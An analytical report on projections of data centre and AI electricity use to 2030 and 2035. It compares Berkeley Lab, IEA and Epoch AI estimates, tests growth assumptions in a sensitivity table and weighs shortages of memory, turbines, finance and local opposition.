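The main official projection for the United States is Berkeley Lab's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. It estimates that data centres used 176 TWh in 2023 and would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7 to 12% of the country's electricity. The range depends on how many AI servers manufacturers ship and how operators run and cool them.

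The IEA's more recent figures are 224 TWh for 2025 and 426 TWh for 2030. Steady growth between them would give about 330 TWh in 2028, at the bottom of Berkeley Lab's range. To reach the top of that range by 2028, use would have to grow by 37% a year from the IEA's 2025 figure. The IEA's estimate of American use in 2023, 154 TWh, also differs from Berkeley Lab's.

### A projection by hand

A much higher projection takes only two numbers. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has done, and that chips do 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year. The power they need then grows by:

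**3.3 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.4-fold a year**

Starting from 155 TWh in 2025, AI-focused data centres would use about 860 TWh in 2027 and 11,300 TWh in 2030, or two-fifths of the world's electricity use in 2025. This can't happen by 2030, because at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the data centres would cost nearly $70 trillion, more than half of what the world economy produces in a year.

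The calculation doesn't fit the recent past either. It gives a 2.4-fold rise in AI-focused data centres' electricity use in 2025, but the IEA estimates that the rise was 1.5-fold. Better chips alone can't explain the gap, because efficiency would have had to rise 2.2-fold in a year, and the highest estimate, from MIT, is 1.55-fold.

The stock of computing may have grown more slowly than 3.3-fold in 2025. If it grew 2.3-fold and chips improved at MIT's rate, power would have grown 1.48-fold, almost exactly the IEA's figure.

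Some of the new capacity may also have stood partly empty, since operators take time to fill a new building, but this seems unlikely to explain why electricity use grew so much less than capacity. The IEA reports from satellite images that the capacity of "AI factories", the most advanced AI data centres, more than tripled in 18 months, or at least doubled each year. If the delay in filling buildings were the same every year, electricity use would grow as fast as capacity, only later. For 2.4-fold growth in capacity to produce only 1.5-fold growth in electricity use, the share of capacity in use would have had to fall by more than a third in one year.

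The two growth rates may also cover different equipment. An AI-focused data centre contains ordinary servers and older equipment as well as new accelerators. If 37% of its electricity use in 2024 grew 2.4-fold and the rest stayed level, the total would have grown 1.5-fold. This difference in coverage and slower growth in computing probably explain most of the gap. The IEA's figure is also a model estimate, since nobody meters all these buildings separately.

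### Epoch AI's 30 gigawatts

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centres had a total power capacity of about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025, similar to the peak demand of New York State. If they ran at full power for a year, they would use 263 TWh, 70% more than the IEA's figure of 155 TWh.

Growth during the year and partial use of capacity account for most of this difference. If capacity grew by 50% over 2025 and reached 30 gigawatts in mid-November, it averaged about 26 gigawatts for the year, which would use 227 TWh at full power. Epoch AI says data centres typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity, which gives between 136 and 182 TWh. The IEA's figure is near the middle of that range and implies an average load of 68%.

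If capacity grew 2.4-fold instead, it would average about 22 gigawatts over the year, and the same loads would give 118 to 157 TWh. The IEA's figure is still within this range, but barely.

An average load of 68% is well above the 48% that the IEA gives for all data centres, which is plausible because accelerators are too expensive to leave idle. The two estimates cover slightly different equipment, since Epoch AI aims to count AI computing wherever it is, while the IEA counts whole buildings that specialise in AI. Still, they are close enough to suggest that neither is wrong by a factor of two.

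### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the growth in 2025. It assumes that the stock of computing grows 2.1-fold a year and the energy efficiency of chips improves 1.4-fold, so electricity use grows by 50% a year. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

| Assumption changed | New value | AI-focused data centres in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,180 |
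| Growth in computing | 1.75-fold or 3.3-fold a year | 470 or 11,300 |
| Gain in chip efficiency | 1.55-fold or 1.3-fold a year | 710 or 1,700 |
| Length of the boom | 50% growth until 2027, then 15% | 530 |
| Electricity use in 2025 | 25% lower or higher | 880 or 1,470 |
| Average load in 2030 | 60% or 80%, instead of 70% | 1,010 or 1,350 |
| PUE in 2030 | 1.1 instead of 1.2 | 1,080 |

Growth in computing is by far the largest source of uncertainty in the projection. It has the same mathematical weight as chip efficiency, since only the ratio of the two affects the result, but it is much less certain. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.3-fold to 1.55-fold, while computing could plausibly grow from less than twofold to more than threefold a year for at least a year or two. An error in a growth rate also compounds over five years, whereas an error in the starting point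 or the PUE is applied only once.

The IEA's figure of 465 TWh is close to the lowest result in the table. If efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, that figure implies that the stock of AI computing grows about 1.74-fold a year, or 16-fold by 2030. At 3.3-fold a year, the stock would grow nearly 400-fold by 2030.

The efficiency row holds computing fixed. It leaves out the rebound effect, so it probably exaggerates how much electricity better chips would save.

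### Shortages of memory, turbines and grid connections

Memory chips are likely to limit growth until at least the end of 2027. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of fast memory in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. Fast memory takes three times as much silicon wafer to make as the same amount of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Manufacturers are building new factories, but each takes about two years.

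Analysts cited by the IEA say current production can support at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. With an extra fifth for cooling and electrical losses, two years at that rate would add 60 gigawatts to Epoch AI's figure of 30. Even if no old servers were retired, capacity would only triple, growing by 73% a year. That leaves room for the 50% growth of 2025 to continue for a while, but not for 2.4-fold annual growth.

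The conflict in the Middle East could tighten the limit further. Chip factories need helium for cooling, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before strikes damaged its plants. Josh You of Epoch AI concludes in a newsletter that a long crisis would probably slow the expansion of data centres but not derail it.

Power equipment is also scarce. Buyers wait two to three years for a transformer and about five for a gas turbine, and turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025. Some American developers plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas power stations, but this makes the turbine shortage worse. A data centre that relies on its own plant needs spare turbines for breakdowns and sudden swings in load. The IEA estimates that developers must therefore install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs. Only about a fifth of these projects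 had started clearing land or building when the IEA checked satellite images. The IEA expects such plants to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030.

Another Epoch AI newsletter argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Electricity's small share of the cost of AI supports this. If electricity is 7% of the combined cost of building and powering a data centre, tripling its price raises the total by only 14%. A company that expects to earn money from its chips would pay that to start a year earlier. But turbines take time to build even when buyers pay high prices, so this argument is stronger for 2030 than for 2027.

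### Money and local opposition

The IEA's Base Case requires $3.9 trillion of data centre investment between 2026 and 2030. The leading cloud companies plan capital spending of $715 billion in 2026, which is 75% more than in 2025 and will take up almost all the cash from their operations. They have started to borrow heavily, and normally cash-rich AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025. From October 2025 to February 2026, the share prices of the large cloud companies and chip designers stagnated, and smaller cloud companies lost almost all their gains since March 2025. If lenders and shareholders lose confidence, construction could slow well before it reaches any physical limit.

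However, the Base Case doesn't require spending to grow much further. Five years at $715 billion a year comes to $3.6 trillion, nearly the whole amount, although those companies spend some of that money on other things and other companies also build data centres.

Opposition from residents has become a more serious obstacle in the United States. It blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to figures the IEA cites. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air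 pollution.

These votes will probably affect where companies build more than how much they build, at least at first. A developer that one town rejects can try another, and many governments still want data centres; at least 37 states offered them tax incentives in late 2025. But moving delays the project, especially if the developer has to join a new queue for a grid connection. Opposition would matter much more if it spread to state legislatures, which could end the tax incentives or restrict construction statewide.

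### The case for caution

Koomey argues that the growth in electricity demand is real but local. In a talk to Ohio manufacturers in August 2026, he compared demand in four of the state's utility areas since 2019 and found significant recent growth in only one, AEP Ohio. He sees the same pattern nationally, with demand growing in parts of Virginia, Texas, Georgia, California and Ohio, while many states have no growth.

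This is a good argument against building power stations everywhere, but it doesn't show that the IEA's total is too high. Data centres cluster, so their electricity use could double without most utilities noticing. Even in the IEA's projection, data centres account for slightly less than 10% of the growth in global electricity demand to 2030.

Lovins worries that investors will lose money on power plants nobody needs, as they did after the 1999 forecast. The risk is greater when the customer is an AI company, because a gas plant can run for decades, while the chips it powers may be obsolete in five or six years. If demand falls short, a utility may pass the cost of the unused plant on to its other customers. Even without knowing whose forecast is right, regulators can reduce this risk by making data centre developers pay in advance for the grid connections and power stations they request.

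Forecasts based on connection queues warrant the most caution. The IEA's Base Case warrants less, because it already assumes that the growth of AI-focused data centres halves. Because of the shortages, the IEA also did not raise that case when investment and project lists grew.

### The case that long-run forecasts are too low

The IEA's figures for 2035 are harder to defend than those for 2030. In the Base Case, total electricity use grows by 14% a year until 2030 and then by less than 5% a year. Yet the IEA expects the shortages that now limit growth to ease after 2030, and says demand could exceed its projections. Even in the Lift-Off Case, growth after 2030 is only about 10% a year, below the average since 2017. If use matches the Base Case in 2030 and then grows by 12% a year, it will reach about 1,670 TWh in 2035, slightly more than in the highest case.

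One possible reason for this slowdown is that shipment forecasts end around 2030, leaving the model without data on orders or factory plans. The IEA calls its 2035 figures exploratory because demand growth is so uncertain.

Agents also make it less likely that demand will level off as people run out of time to use AI. The IEA notes that agents can keep working when no user is waiting for an answer, so the hours in a day no longer limit how much computing one person can use. The limit is then the value of the agents' work, which could rise quickly if they become able to do more of what companies now pay people to do.

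All these projections leave out AI's effect on energy use in the rest of the economy, which could be larger than the electricity used by data centres. The IEA estimates that if AI raises the world's economic output by 1.3 to 3.8% in 2035, energy demand would be 6 to 19 exajoules (0.9 to 2.6%) higher. An exajoule is about 278 TWh, and data centres use about 4.3 exajoules that year in the Base Case. AI could also save more than 13 exajoules by helping factories, buildings and vehicles use less energy, but only if its existing uses spread widely. The IEA warns against adding these figures together to get a net effect, because some are much more uncertain than others.
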